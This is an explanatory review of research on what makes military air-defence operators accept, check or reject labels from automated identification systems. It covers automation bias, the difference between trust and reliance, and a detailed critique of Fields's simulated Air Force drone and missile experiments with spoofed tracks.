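# What makes military operators act on information from automated systems in command and control

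## What does an operator decide when a machine identifies an aircraft?

Command and control (C2) means directing military forces, and also the people and systems that do it. Much of what commanders know about a battle reaches them through computers. Sensors detect objects, software combines the readings and labels what they show, and other software may recommend a response. A decision aid is a system that identifies, warns or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. The US Air Force depends heavily on such systems. In *The Effect of External Safeguards on Human-Information System Trust*, Fields (2001), an Air Force captain, treated this dependence as a weakness because an officer who acts on information without seeing the evidence behind it also acts on any errors in it and any changes an enemy has made.

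Psychologists and engineers have asked since at least the 1970s what makes people act on the output of an automated system, and trust has been a leading answer. Air defence is a good place to test that answer. A console operator has to decide, sometimes within a minute, whether a symbol on a screen represents an enemy aircraft. A wrong decision can kill a friendly crew or let an attacker through.

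### From radar return to missile launch

Suppose radar detects a single aircraft flying towards a defended base. The system turns the radar returns into a track, the symbol that stands for the aircraft on operators' displays.

The US Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019), the service's doctrine for winning control of the air, defines combat identification as characterising a detected object accurately enough to support a decision to engage it. This means establishing, at three levels, whether the object is friend, foe or neutral, what type of aircraft or missile it is, and what it intends. Commanders prefer electronic methods because they are the fastest and most reliable. One is Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), in which a station on the ground or in the air sends a signal and the aircraft's equipment replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly,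 but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since the aircraft's equipment can fail and the station sending the signal can lack the right codes. Both problems occurred before an American missile destroyed a British Tornado jet over Kuwait in 2003, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

The track then gets a label, usually friendly, hostile or unknown, and the system passes it to other units by data link, voice or text. How much of this the operator does depends on the setting. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system, with Aegis, its counterpart on Navy ships, which works in much the same way. With manual identification, the operator weighs the track's location, speed, IFF response and electronic emissions and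 assigns the label. With automatic identification, software does both. In a more automated setting, the software also picks out the threatening tracks, but the operator still gives the order to engage. In the most automated setting, the system fires by itself at anything that meets set criteria, and the operator can only halt it.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that both systems follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace afterwards why an input produced an output. The outputs of models that learn from data are harder to trace. This difference may matter less to operators than it seems, because they don't have time to trace an output while working at a console.

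Several people may be involved between a machine's identification of an aircraft and the launch of a missile, and "the operator" can be any of them. An area air defence commander sets the identification procedures for the whole theatre. Below that commander, a control and reporting centre runs the radars in its sector, identifies aircraft, and directs fighters and missile batteries. The commander may also delegate to it the authority to engage. AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System) radar aircraft can also identify hostile aircraft and assign weapons to them. The crew of a battery or ship is last in the chain and keeps the right to fire in self-defence. The US Air Force urges "great caution" when a weapon system makes identifications on its own, because of the danger of fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own side.

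The time an operator has to decide varies a good deal. The Ministry of Defence said the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute; the trade publication FlightGlobal put it at less than a minute, with up to 50 tracks for the crew to monitor. The captain of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, decided to engage about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft was a possible threat, according to the official report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. More recently, the USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets over the Red Sea between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

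### Accept, check or reject

Suppose the system labels an approaching track "hostile". The operator can accept the label and act as if it were true, or reject it and treat the aircraft as friendly or unknown. If verification is possible, the operator can instead check the label by consulting a second source or the raw radar data, sending another IFF query, or calling a neighbouring unit.

Checking takes time while the aircraft keeps approaching, but waiting sometimes provides new information. The British inquiry judged that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. After any check, the operator must still accept or reject the label. Since the label may be right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes.

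| | Operator accepts "hostile" | Operator rejects "hostile" |
|---|---|---|
| **Label is right** | Correct acceptance: the operator engages an enemy | Under-reliance: an enemy gets through |
| **Label is wrong** | Over-reliance: the operator engages a friendly or civilian aircraft | Correct rejection: the operator holds fire |

The risks of accepting and rejecting a "hostile" label are reversed when the label is "friendly". An operator who accepts a wrong "friendly" label lets an attacker through, and one who rejects a correct label endangers a friendly crew.

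A bad outcome in the table does not prove that the operator judged badly. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, calls over-reliance misuse and under-reliance disuse. It defines both by comparison with a rational decision-maker, who relies on the aid whenever doing so brings the larger gain or the smaller loss. Misuse is relying on the aid when ignoring it would have been the better policy, and disuse is the reverse.

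Suppose a system labels an aircraft "hostile". Let *p* be the probability that the label is right, *F* the harm from shooting down a friendly aircraft and *M* the harm from missing an enemy. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F* from firing and *pM* from holding fire, so firing is the better choice only when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If shooting down a friendly aircraft is nine times as bad as missing an enemy, the label must be more than 90% likely to be right.

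*p* also differs from the aid's overall accuracy. If 50 of 1,000 aircraft are hostile, and an aid correctly labels 90 percent of the hostile aircraft and 90 percent of the rest, it will label 45 hostile aircraft and 95 non-hostile ones "hostile". A "hostile" label is then right only about one time in three. An operator told only that the aid was "90 percent accurate" would fire far too readily.

### Errors and automation bias

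Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong direction from the automation, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. A crew commits an error of commission if it engages a friendly aircraft because the system falsely labeled it "hostile". It commits an error of omission if it assumes no aircraft are present because its console gives no alert, and so overlooks one that a second radar has reported.

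Automation bias can produce either error. Mosier and Skitka, the psychologists who coined the term in 1996, described it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental short cut). Kahn and colleagues use the term for any over-reliance on automation. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it covers only cases where the operator neglected other available information. An operator who accepts a wrong label when there is nothing else to look at has made an error but has not shown automation bias.

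People may rely on a machine too much or too little depending on when they see its answer. Dzindolet and colleagues compared experiments in which students looked at about 200 pictures of terrain, each for about three-quarters of a second, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was in them. In one experiment, the students saw an automated detector's answer before giving their own. Their error rate was .27 when the detector was wrong and .13 when it was right, and they made more errors when it was wrong whether its accuracy was 60, 75 or 90 percent. In other experiments, the students saw the detector's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count towards a small reward. Of those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81 percent still chose their own answers.

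Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that seeing the machine's verdict first leads to misuse and that seeing it afterwards leads to disuse. Their conclusion about disuse is convincing. Their conclusion about misuse is less so, because anyone who gives a detector any weight will err more often when it is wrong, even someone who weighs it perfectly. They also measured the two differently, misuse by the error rate over many pictures and disuse by a single choice at the end, and they themselves called the evidence for automation bias indirect.

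### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

In *Trust in automation*, a widely used review, Lee and See argued that an operator's accepting a machine's label does not by itself show that the operator trusts the machine. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent", which can be a machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is acting on what the machine provides. Lee and See linked trust to reliance through a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow.

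Trust does not always determine whether an operator relies on automation. Lee and See describe an operator who trusts the automation and intends to use it but has no time to engage it. Operators may also have to act on equipment they have been told to doubt. A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, warned Aegis crews that their IFF equipment might well be working improperly. It advised them to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that gave no reply, but if time was short, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy".

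Trust is an attitude, so it can fit the machine well or badly. Calibration is the match between how much an operator trusts a system and how reliable the system is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also describe resolution, which is how finely trust varies with capability, and specificity, which is how far trust attaches to particular functions. An operator who trusts a poor system about as much as an excellent one has low resolution. Specificity matters when a system performs some functions better than others. A Patriot operator might have good reason to trust the system to recognise ballistic missiles but much less reason to trust it with aircraft, so a single overall level of trust would be wrong for at least one of them.

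Operators who trust the system far too much tend towards over-reliance, and those who trust it far too little tend towards under-reliance, the two errors in the table. Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee good decisions, though, because time pressure, workload and orders also affect what operators do.

### Three layers of trust

Hoff and Bashir (2015) divided an operator's trust into three layers. Hobbs and Li (2023) apply these layers to aircraft and spacecraft in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*.

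Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Culture and personality influence it; Hobbs and Li cite research in which Mexican citizens were more likely than US citizens to trust automated decision aids. Situational trust depends on the kind of setting. An officer may trust computers with navigation and payroll but be wary of them in combat command. Fields calls his version of this the "situational decision to trust". Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience of a particular system, and it changes as the operator watches the system succeed or fail.

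Armed forces can influence what operators learn about a system, but they can do very little about operators' dispositions except choose different operators. It therefore matters which layer of trust predicts behaviour at the console. The layers are not always easy to separate from behaviour itself. Hobbs and Li illustrate situational trust with an operator who relies more on automation when the workload is high, but the operator's reliance may have increased without any change in trust.

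### Why researchers build small artificial worlds

To find out, researchers need to measure trust and reliance separately, in the same people, over many decisions. They can seldom do this in real air defence. Inquiries follow disasters, so they leave out the far larger number of tracks that crews handled correctly. Researchers also cannot ethically test a live missile battery with false labels.

Researchers therefore use microworlds, computer simulations that keep the main demands of a real task while the experimenter controls events. In a well-known early example, described by Dzindolet and colleagues, Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. The plant had three subsystems, each of which participants could run by hand or leave to automation, and one of them failed from time to time. The simulation recorded what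 participants did, and after each session they answered questionnaires about their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. An air-defence microworld has tracks and labels instead of pumps and heaters. The experimenter knows which labels are false, and so can assign each acceptance or rejection to a cell of the table.

Participants in microworld experiments face no real danger. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a study of future military command, hold that there can be no trust without risk, and Lee and See include vulnerability in their definition of trust. A participant who shoots down a simulated friendly aircraft loses points and is perhaps embarrassed. Microworlds are therefore better for comparing conditions, such as higher and lower workload or whether a check is available, than for predicting how often a real crew would accept a false label.

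Reports of these experiments rely on three statistics. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two measures, such as a trust score and the share of labels accepted, vary together across people. A regression coefficient is the average change in an outcome that goes with a one-unit rise in one factor while the other factors in the calculation stay the same. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no effect. A small p-value is therefore evidence against chance as the explanation, but it does not measure the effect's size or importance.

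## What did officers do in the Air Force's simulated air-defence experiments?

For his master's thesis, Fields ran two air-defence simulations with serving members of the US Air Force. Participants directed armed drones in one and controlled missile sites in the other. He told some participants that the people defending the computer network were very good at their job, and told the rest that those defenders were not. He also falsified the identity of some aircraft for half of the participants. He examined which kinds of trust, if any, were associated with acting on the computer's information. In 2003 Fields, his supervisor David Biros and Gregg Gunsch published a conference paper with the same title as the thesis.

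### A model of trust between people, applied to computers

Fields took his model from *The Meanings of Trust*, in which McKnight and Chervany compared the definitions of trust in 60 books and articles. The definitions varied so much that researchers could not safely compare one study with another. McKnight and Chervany proposed six linked concepts instead of a single definition. Three of them (beliefs, intention and trusting behaviour) form a chain much like Lee and See's, except that the beliefs are that a particular person is benevolent, honest, competent and predictable.

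The other three concepts are not about any particular person. Dispositional trust and the situational decision to trust resemble Hoff and Bashir's dispositional and situational layers. The third, system trust, is the belief that impersonal arrangements, such as regulations, guarantees or contracts, make it safe to depend on someone. McKnight and Chervany compared these arrangements to a safety net.

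Their model was about trust between people. Fields applied it to computers and simplified it. He left out intention, because an officer forms a new intention about every track and a question before each decision might have given away the purpose of the experiment. He turned system trust into the "external safeguard", a person or body outside the system that is believed to protect it. He also added spoofing, in which an enemy covertly alters data so that, for example, a friendly aircraft appears as hostile. He had five hypotheses:

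1. People who trust computers in general also tend to trust them in command and control.
2. Dispositional trust increases trusting behaviour.
3. Situational trust increases trusting behaviour.
4. An effective external safeguard increases trusting behaviour.
5. Spoofing reduces trusting behaviour.

Fields left out intention and recorded only the act, which does not by itself show trust. McKnight and Chervany count an act as trusting behaviour only if the person depends on the other voluntarily and with some feeling of security.

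### The drone experiment

In June 2000, 56 AWACS operators at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma took part, up to four at a time. They ranged from junior enlisted personnel to field-grade officers, and none had more than 50 hours of experience in combat command and control. The experimenters posed as evaluators from the Air Force Research Laboratory testing a new system for controlling drones.

In the scenario, Iraq was about to attack a Saudi city with chemical weapons. Each operator defended a quarter of the airspace with a few armed drones. To identify a track, the operator flew a drone within sensor range of it, and the computer supplied a label. If the label was "hostile", the operator could attack at once or first message an AWACS aircraft, played by an experimenter, for confirmation.

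The instructions encouraged operators to accept the label. The experimenters described the computer as 100 percent accurate and told operators that they could attack a hostile track without further verification. Operators also lost five points for each request to AWACS. But they knew that their data travelled over an unclassified network that an enemy might attack. A simulated Network Security Force protected the network. Half the operators heard that this force was 90 percent effective at detecting attacks and defending the network, and the other half heard 60 percent.

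Five minutes into the simulation, every operator received a warning that hostile forces had tried to attack the network and that its defenders believed they had neutralised the threat. Two new tracks appeared about ten seconds later. For half of the operators, one was a friendly aircraft labelled "hostile" and the other a hostile aircraft labelled "friendly". Anyone who destroyed the friendly aircraft heard an alarm, had to close a warning message and lost 100 points.

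Twenty operators destroyed the track. Three others were suspicious of it, asked AWACS and learned what it really was. The schedule assigned 28 people to the spoofed groups, and Fields does not report what the rest did.

The 20 operators accepted a wrong label when they could have checked it. This is consistent with automation bias, but workload is a simpler explanation for at least some of them. Operators told Fields afterwards that they had been too busy to contact AWACS or had forgotten that they could. Each had to move and refuel drones, identify tracks and attack, with 48 tracks in the simulation. Fields called this task saturation, and a later experiment varied the workload directly.

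The problem also affected his main measure. He counted each operator's requests to AWACS and treated fewer requests as more trusting behaviour. Most operators made none, so he analysed only whether each had ever asked. His statistics imply that 36 of the 55 people in the analysis never did. The measure doesn't separate those who presumably trusted the computer from those who had no time to ask or had forgotten the option.

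### The missile experiment

Fields designed a second experiment to fix these problems. The participants were 38 officers, from second lieutenants to colonels, most of whom worked outside command and control. They defended airspace near Taiwan against a Chinese attack, using fixed radar and missile sites. Fields cut the number of tracks from 48 to 23, and the officers who tried out the new version were comfortable with its pace.

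To make the defenders more vivid, the experimenters introduced two people as the network's attacker and its defender, who then went into the next room and took no further part. Nearly all the officers said afterwards that they had believed the contest was real. The experimenters told some officers that the defender was 97 percent effective and told the others that the figure was 57 percent.

The officers identified each aircraft by comparing its symbol on the display with text messages from the radar sites. After a warning of a network attack, half of the officers saw four friendly aircraft falsely labelled "hostile". Fields had altered both the symbols and the messages, so comparing them could not reveal the false labels, and this time the officers had no AWACS to ask. The missile experiment could not show automation bias because the officers had no other evidence to neglect.

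Fields had no requests to count, so instead measured trusting behaviour by averaging officers' confidence ratings. Before attacking a track, officers rated their confidence in its identity from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). A confidence rating is closer to an attitude than to reliance. The ratings may also leave out the clearest cases of distrust, because officers who doubted a label enough to hold fire gave no rating.

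The ratings also determined the score. A higher rating earned more points if the aircraft was an enemy and lost more if it was friendly. The last three columns of this table give the average points an officer could expect from firing, depending on how likely the aircraft was to be an enemy.

| Rating | Enemy destroyed | Friendly destroyed | Expected points at 69% | Expected points at 75% | Expected points at 90% |
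|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | −40 | **1.4** | 5 | 14 |
| 2 | +40 | −90 | −0.3 | 7.5 | 27 |
| 3 | +70 | −160 | −1.3 | 12.5 | 47 |
| 4 | +110 | −250 | −1.6 | **20** | 74 |
| 5 | +160 | −500 | −44.6 | −5 | **94** |

Let *p* be the probability that the aircraft is an enemy. A rating of 5 earns 160*p* − 500(1 − *p*) points on average, which simplifies to 660*p* − 500. A rating of 4 earns 360*p* − 250, and a rating of 1 earns 60*p* − 40. The best rating is therefore 5 when *p* is above 83 percent, 4 when it is between 70 and 83 percent, and 1 when it is below 70 percent, so ratings of 2 and 3 are never best.

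An officer trying to maximise their score would therefore give a 5 whether they were 84 or 99 percent sure, so the ratings would not show even a large loss of confidence within that range. The same officer would drop from a 4 to a 1 if their confidence fell from 71 to 69 percent. Fields suspected that some officers had rated tracks this way, ignoring the instruction to treat the simulation as real. The ratings did bunch towards the top of the scale, which would happen if officers were fairly sure of most tracks and were trying to maximise their score, but would also happen if they were simply confident.

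### Trust in computers for combat was the best predictor

The table below gives the results for each hypothesis. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below .05, but Fields also accepted results below .10 as "marginally significant".

| Hypothesis | Drone experiment (55 people) | Missile experiment (38 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional and situational trust go together | Yes: correlation .37, p = .003 | Yes: correlation .60, p < .001 |
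| Dispositional trust increases trusting behaviour | No clear effect, p = .401 | No clear effect, p = .761 |
| Situational trust increases trusting behaviour | Weak support, p = .069 | Weak support, p = .076 |
| An effective safeguard increases trusting behaviour | No clear effect, p = .881 | Weak evidence of the opposite, p = .077 |
| Spoofing reduces trusting behaviour | No clear effect, p = .822 | No clear effect, p = .965 |

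The looser threshold matters because Fields tested four possible influences on behaviour in each experiment. If none had an effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below .10 would still be about one in three.

The firmest result is the link between trust in computers in general and trust in computers in command and control. This is not surprising. The questionnaires asked for agreement with statements such as "I feel I can depend on most computer systems", and then with similar statements about computers in combat. People who agree with one are likely to agree with the other, partly because the wording is so close, but the link was far from perfect. In both experiments, the average score was lower for computers in command and control than for computers in general. The scores were 3.3 and 3.8 respectively on a five-point scale in the drone experiment, and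 4.9 and 5.3 on a seven-point scale in the missile experiment.

Situational trust was the only kind of trust that came close to predicting behaviour. In the drone experiment, a one-point rise in situational trust went with about a two-thirds drop in the odds of asking AWACS (the chance of asking divided by the chance of not asking). This estimate was very uncertain, as the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a 90 percent drop to a 9 percent rise. In the missile experiment, the average confidence rating rose by about 0.3 with each one-point rise in situational trust.

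Neither result would be convincing alone, but together they are stronger evidence, because Fields predicted the direction in advance and found it in two separate groups with two different measures of behaviour. Combining the two p-values by a standard method gives about .01, which makes chance a less likely explanation. This does not show that trust caused the behaviour, because Fields measured participants' trust and did not vary it. In the drone experiment, he also gave the trust questionnaire after the training, in which the experimenters had called the system 100 percent accurate. Operators who believed this may have both scored higher on trust and seen less reason to ask AWACS. He avoided this problem in the missile experiment by giving the trust questionnaires before the training.

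In the drone experiment, dispositional trust, or trust in computers in general, added nothing detectable once Fields had taken situational trust into account. This does not establish his broader conclusion that trust in computers in general does not carry over into command and control. Dispositional trust also went with fewer requests to AWACS, with the odds falling by about 44 percent for each one-point rise. That estimate was not significant, but it was so uncertain that the true effect could have been larger than that of situational trust. A significant result for one kind of trust and a non-significant result for the other do not show that the two effects differ. The effects were especially hard to separate because people who scored high on one kind of trust tended to score high on the other.

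He had a questionnaire about trust in the simulator, which would have come closer to measuring learned trust. In a trial run of the drone experiment, officers said they could not answer such questions about a system they had never used, so he left the questionnaire out. He put it back for the missile experiment but reported no results from it.

### Did spoofing really have no effect?

Fields called it surprising and disturbing that spoofing had no measurable effect on behaviour. If operators went on trusting a system after seeing an enemy corrupt it, an attacker could fool them repeatedly. But the experiment was small and could have missed an effect.

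In the drone experiment, the statistical test did not give a usable estimate of how spoofing affected the odds of asking AWACS. The regression coefficient for spoofing was −9.455, which, taken literally, means that spoofing changed those odds by a factor of nearly 13,000. But the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate, was 42. That gives a confidence interval from about −92 to +73, which includes extremely large effects in either direction.

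Numbers like these usually appear when everyone in some group behaved in the same way, for example if none of them ever asked AWACS. The calculation then has no finite answer, and the p-value is useless even if the real effect is large. Other figures in the thesis suggest that this happened. Fields reports an overall fit equivalent to a chi-square of about 21, where a higher number means the predictors together explain more of the behaviour. On the same scale, the four predictors' separate scores add up to only about 4. Something in the model was predicting behaviour quite well, most likely spoofing, or spoofing in combination with the safeguard. A note to the results lists what appears to be a term for this combination, but the results do not include it. Spoofing may therefore have had a sizeable effect in the drone experiment that the method could not test, though the direction of any such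 effect is unclear.

The missile experiment had only 38 participants, so it would probably have missed an effect smaller than about 0.6 of a point on the confidence scale. Its results don't rule out that spoofing raised or lowered the average rating by nearly half a point.

The design also made an effect hard to find in both experiments. Everyone was warned of a network attack, including the people who saw no spoofed tracks, so Fields could measure only the effect of the false labels, not that of the warning. The spoofing started only after five minutes, and participants would normally discover it only after destroying a friendly aircraft. The totals included requests and ratings from before that discovery, which would have diluted any change.

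It is uncertain how many officers discovered the spoofing in the missile experiment. Fields reports that all 20 people who destroyed a spoofed aircraft closed the warning message, but he uses the same sentence for the drone experiment. Only about half of the 38 officers had spoofed tracks, so either nearly all of that half fired or he carried the figure over by mistake.

Fields offered two explanations. One was the scoring system. The other was that participants may have kept accepting labels because they were confident they could spot false tracks themselves, but he had not measured this confidence. Other experiments better test how tampering affects reliance.

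### Why would a better defender lower confidence?

In the missile experiment, officers who heard that the network's defender was 97 percent effective gave lower confidence ratings than those who heard it was 57 percent effective. Fields expected this result least.

In his summary of the thesis, he attributes this negative effect to both experiments, but only the missile experiment provides evidence for it. The drone experiment could not show whether safeguards raised or lowered the odds of asking AWACS, because the confidence interval ran from a fivefold decrease to a sixfold increase.

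Fields gives the coefficient for the effect in the missile experiment as −.282 in one chapter and −.406 in another, and the coefficient for situational trust as .353 and then .309. Both pairs make sense if the first number is standardised (measured in standard deviations) and the second is in points on the rating scale. If so, the better defender lowered the average rating by about 0.4 of a point, with a confidence interval from a fall of almost 0.9 to a tiny rise. Two other discrepancies look like slips. Fields gives the p-value for spoofing in the drone experiment as both .822 and .882, and the p-value for dispositional trust in the missile experiment as both .761 and .307. In each case the first figure fits his other numbers.

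Fields attributed the reversal to disappointed expectations. Officers who had heard that the defender was excellent expected reliable information, so a false label would have shocked them more and made them lose more trust in the system. He cited earlier research in which people trusted automation less after it made an error.

The other results fit Fields's explanation poorly, though the experiment is too small to rule it out. Only the officers who saw spoofed tracks had expectations that could be disappointed, so the defender's reputation should have lowered their confidence and made little difference to the other officers. Suppose that the four groups were the same size and that confidence fell only among officers who had both the 97 percent defender and the spoofed tracks. To produce an average effect of 0.4, that group's ratings would have to be about 0.8 of a point below everyone else's.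 Spoofing would then also have an average effect of about −0.4, but Fields found that its effect was almost exactly zero. The average rating in each of the four groups would have been a more direct test, but he did not report these averages.

The warning message is a better explanation. Fields used one percentage for the defender's ability both to detect attacks and to defend against them. Skill at defence is a reason to trust the labels on the screen, but skill at detection is a reason to believe the defender who reports an attack, and so to doubt the labels. All 38 officers received such a report, and those with the 97 percent defender had good reason to take it seriously, while those with the 57 percent defender could more easily dismiss it as a false alarm. This would lower confidence among officers with the better defender whether or not they saw spoofed tracks, which matches what Fields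 found.

It may also explain why the reversal did not appear in the drone experiment. The warning there included the defenders' belief that they had neutralised the threat, which would be more reassuring if the defenders were reliable. The warning in the missile experiment mentioned only that an attack had been detected. This explanation is untested, and chance remains a serious possibility because the result had a p-value of .077 and went against the prediction.

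What the officers believed is also somewhat uncertain. Fields accidentally left out the question testing whether they remembered the defender's rating. In the drone experiment, almost everyone who answered that question got it right, but 17 of the 55 operators thought the defenders were part of the drone system, not an outside safeguard, until the experimenters corrected them.

McKnight and Chervany defined system trust as a person's belief in the safeguards, and telling people that a safeguard is effective may not make them feel protected. Fields asked the drone operators whether the Network Security Force made them feel safe, but he analysed only what the experimenters had told them. The difference has also mattered in online shopping. *Shifting Factors and the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals* found that structural assurance of the kind McKnight and Chervany described affected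 consumers' trust in a web business, but, as its title indicates, third-party seals of approval were ineffective.

Fields suggested that command-and-control units might want to create doubt about how effective their safeguards are, to avoid the loss of confidence he found. On this evidence, that would be a mistake. If the warning caused the effect, the officers with the better defender were responding sensibly to a credible report of an attack, and a unit that followed his advice would teach its people to ignore such reports.

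## Does trusting machines in general predict acting on them?

Fields found no clear effect of dispositional trust on what officers did, but his experiments were too small to settle the question. Other researchers have since measured dispositional trust among students, pilots, drone operators and cadets, and some also recorded behaviour. People who trust machines in general tend to say they trust a particular machine. It is much less clear whether they act on its output more often, and any such effect is probably very small.

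### What trust questionnaires measure

Researchers measure dispositional trust by asking people how strongly they agree with general statements about machines. They measure trust in one system with similar statements about "the system". Some questionnaires contain both kinds. The second and fourth examples below come from the 19 statements of Körber's trust scale, listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025). The other two come from experiments described later in this section.

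| Statement | What an answer reveals |
|---|---|
| "I believe in human goodness." | Trust in people |
| "One should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems." | Caution towards automation in general |
| "I think artificial intelligence, on balance, is more accurate than humans." | Opinion of one broad technology |
| "The system works reliably." | Trust in one system |

Researchers have measured general trust with statements like each of the first three, although someone could easily agree with one and not another. None of the four measures behaviour, since an officer might agree that the system works reliably and still call a neighbouring unit before firing.

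The most popular questionnaire about trust in a single system is by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). They had people rate how closely various words related to trust or distrust, grouped the words by their ratings, and wrote 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system". Users rate each statement from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, so researchers reverse those ratings before adding up all 12.

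Adding up answers about trust and distrust into one score assumes that distrust is simply a lack of trust. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) tested this for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, using 503 completed questionnaires from six experiments. They used factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, and found that trust and distrust were related but separate. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues reached the same conclusion with 1,485 people who had watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems at work.

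A single total can therefore hide the difference between someone who has no feelings about a system and someone who has strong but conflicting ones. A person who answers 1 to every item, and so neither trusts nor distrusts the system, scores 42. A person who answers 7 to every item, and so reports both strong trust and strong distrust, scores 54. Both scores are near the middle of the scale, which runs from 12 to 84.

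The questionnaire has other faults. Wright and colleagues found that some statements were nearly duplicates; answers to two of them correlated at .90. Another statement is about familiarity, so a crew that knew a bad system well would score higher on trust. Jian and colleagues never tested whether their scale agreed with other measures of trust, and expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database add that they did not report how they turned the words into statements. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the scale skews answers towards the positive end.

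"Trust" can also mean different things in different experiments. Yamani, Long and colleagues compared the Jian scale with a newer one and concluded that the two scales measure different attitudes (*Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, 2024).

### General trust predicts what people say about a system

In *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* (2016), Pearson, Welk and colleagues asked 126 students to choose the safest route for a military convoy through a hostile city. A computer map showed enemy territory and the sites of past bombs, which made one route look safest. An intelligence officer on video recommended another. Before the task, the students rated ten statements such as "I believe in human goodness". After choosing a route, they rated their trust in the map and in the officer.

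Students with more general trust said they trusted both sources more. The standardised coefficient, which can be read much like a correlation here, was .34 for the map and .50 for the officer. Faith in human goodness is a little odd as a predictor of trust in a map. Some people may give generous ratings to everything on a questionnaire, which would produce a link between any two trust questionnaires.

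General trust did not significantly predict which route the students chose, but this was a poor test. Each student made only one choice, between two sources. A trusting person would trust both sources more than other people do, so the two effects would at least partly cancel out. Pearson and colleagues also conceded that their map was not true automation, since it pointed to a clear answer but did not take over the user's task.

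Experience can change what people think of a system without changing their general trust in automation. In *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation* (2026), Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues surveyed 38 drone operators. Those with at least 100 hours in crewed aircraft had about the same general trust as those with fewer, but they rated drone systems as significantly less trustworthy. With so few operators, the survey could have missed a moderate difference in general trust. It also did not measure whether the experienced pilots overrode their drones more often.

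### Stated trust is only weakly linked to behaviour

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, measured general trust, trust in one system and behaviour in the same people. Seventeen US Army aviators, who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours, did four simulated tasks at once: communications, system monitoring, target tracking and resource management. They could hand any of these to automation. They rated six statements about automation in general beforehand and filled in the Jian scale after each of four five-minute trials. The computer recorded when they turned the automation on unprompted, when they turned it on because a prompt suggested it, and how long they left it on.

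Aviators who trusted machines more in general gave the system higher scores on the Jian trust scale. The result was only just significant (p = .047), though the effect was equivalent to a correlation of about .5. Neither general trust nor the Jian score significantly predicted any of the three behaviours (p = .386 to .990).

The kind of task mattered much more. Out of 68 opportunities for each task, the aviators handed resource management to the automation 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. They used the automation about as much at 70 percent reliability as at 90 percent.

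Ranes and colleagues concluded that there is a gap between belief and behaviour. But their experiment can only rule out a strong link, because with 17 people a correlation has to reach about .48 to be significant. The aviators were also handing over tasks, which is different from deciding whether a "hostile" label is true.

Combining many experiments gives a better estimate. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), Patton collected correlations between people's stated trust in automation and how much they used it or agreed with it. The weighted average was .15, although the dissertation also gives .13. At .15, trust accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in behaviour. If researchers split a large group into a more trusting half and a less trusting half, about 55 percent of the more trusting half would rely on the automation more than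 the typical person does, compared with 50 percent if trust made no difference.

The individual correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, and the highest came from six people. Some experiments contributed several correlations from the same participants. The average is therefore rough, but it is about the same whether the correlations are weighted by sample size or counted equally.

In their journal article *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) also called the correlation "quite low". They found that when experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use of the automation.

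Patton found a stronger link between trust and where people looked. People who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less, with an average correlation of −.31. She suggested that eye movements might be the best behavioural measure of trust, but this average comes from two experiments with 41 people in total.

Nearly all of these correlations are for trust in the system that people were using. The correlation between general trust and behaviour is probably lower still. If general trust affects behaviour only by raising trust in the particular system, the expected correlation is that between general trust and trust in the system (.34 to .5) multiplied by that between trust in the system and behaviour (.15), which gives .05 to .075. An experimenter would need roughly 1,400 to 3,000 participants for a good chance of detecting an effect that small. Fields had 55 in one experiment and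 38 in the other, so he would probably have found no effect even if a small one existed.

### Specific attitudes should predict specific acts

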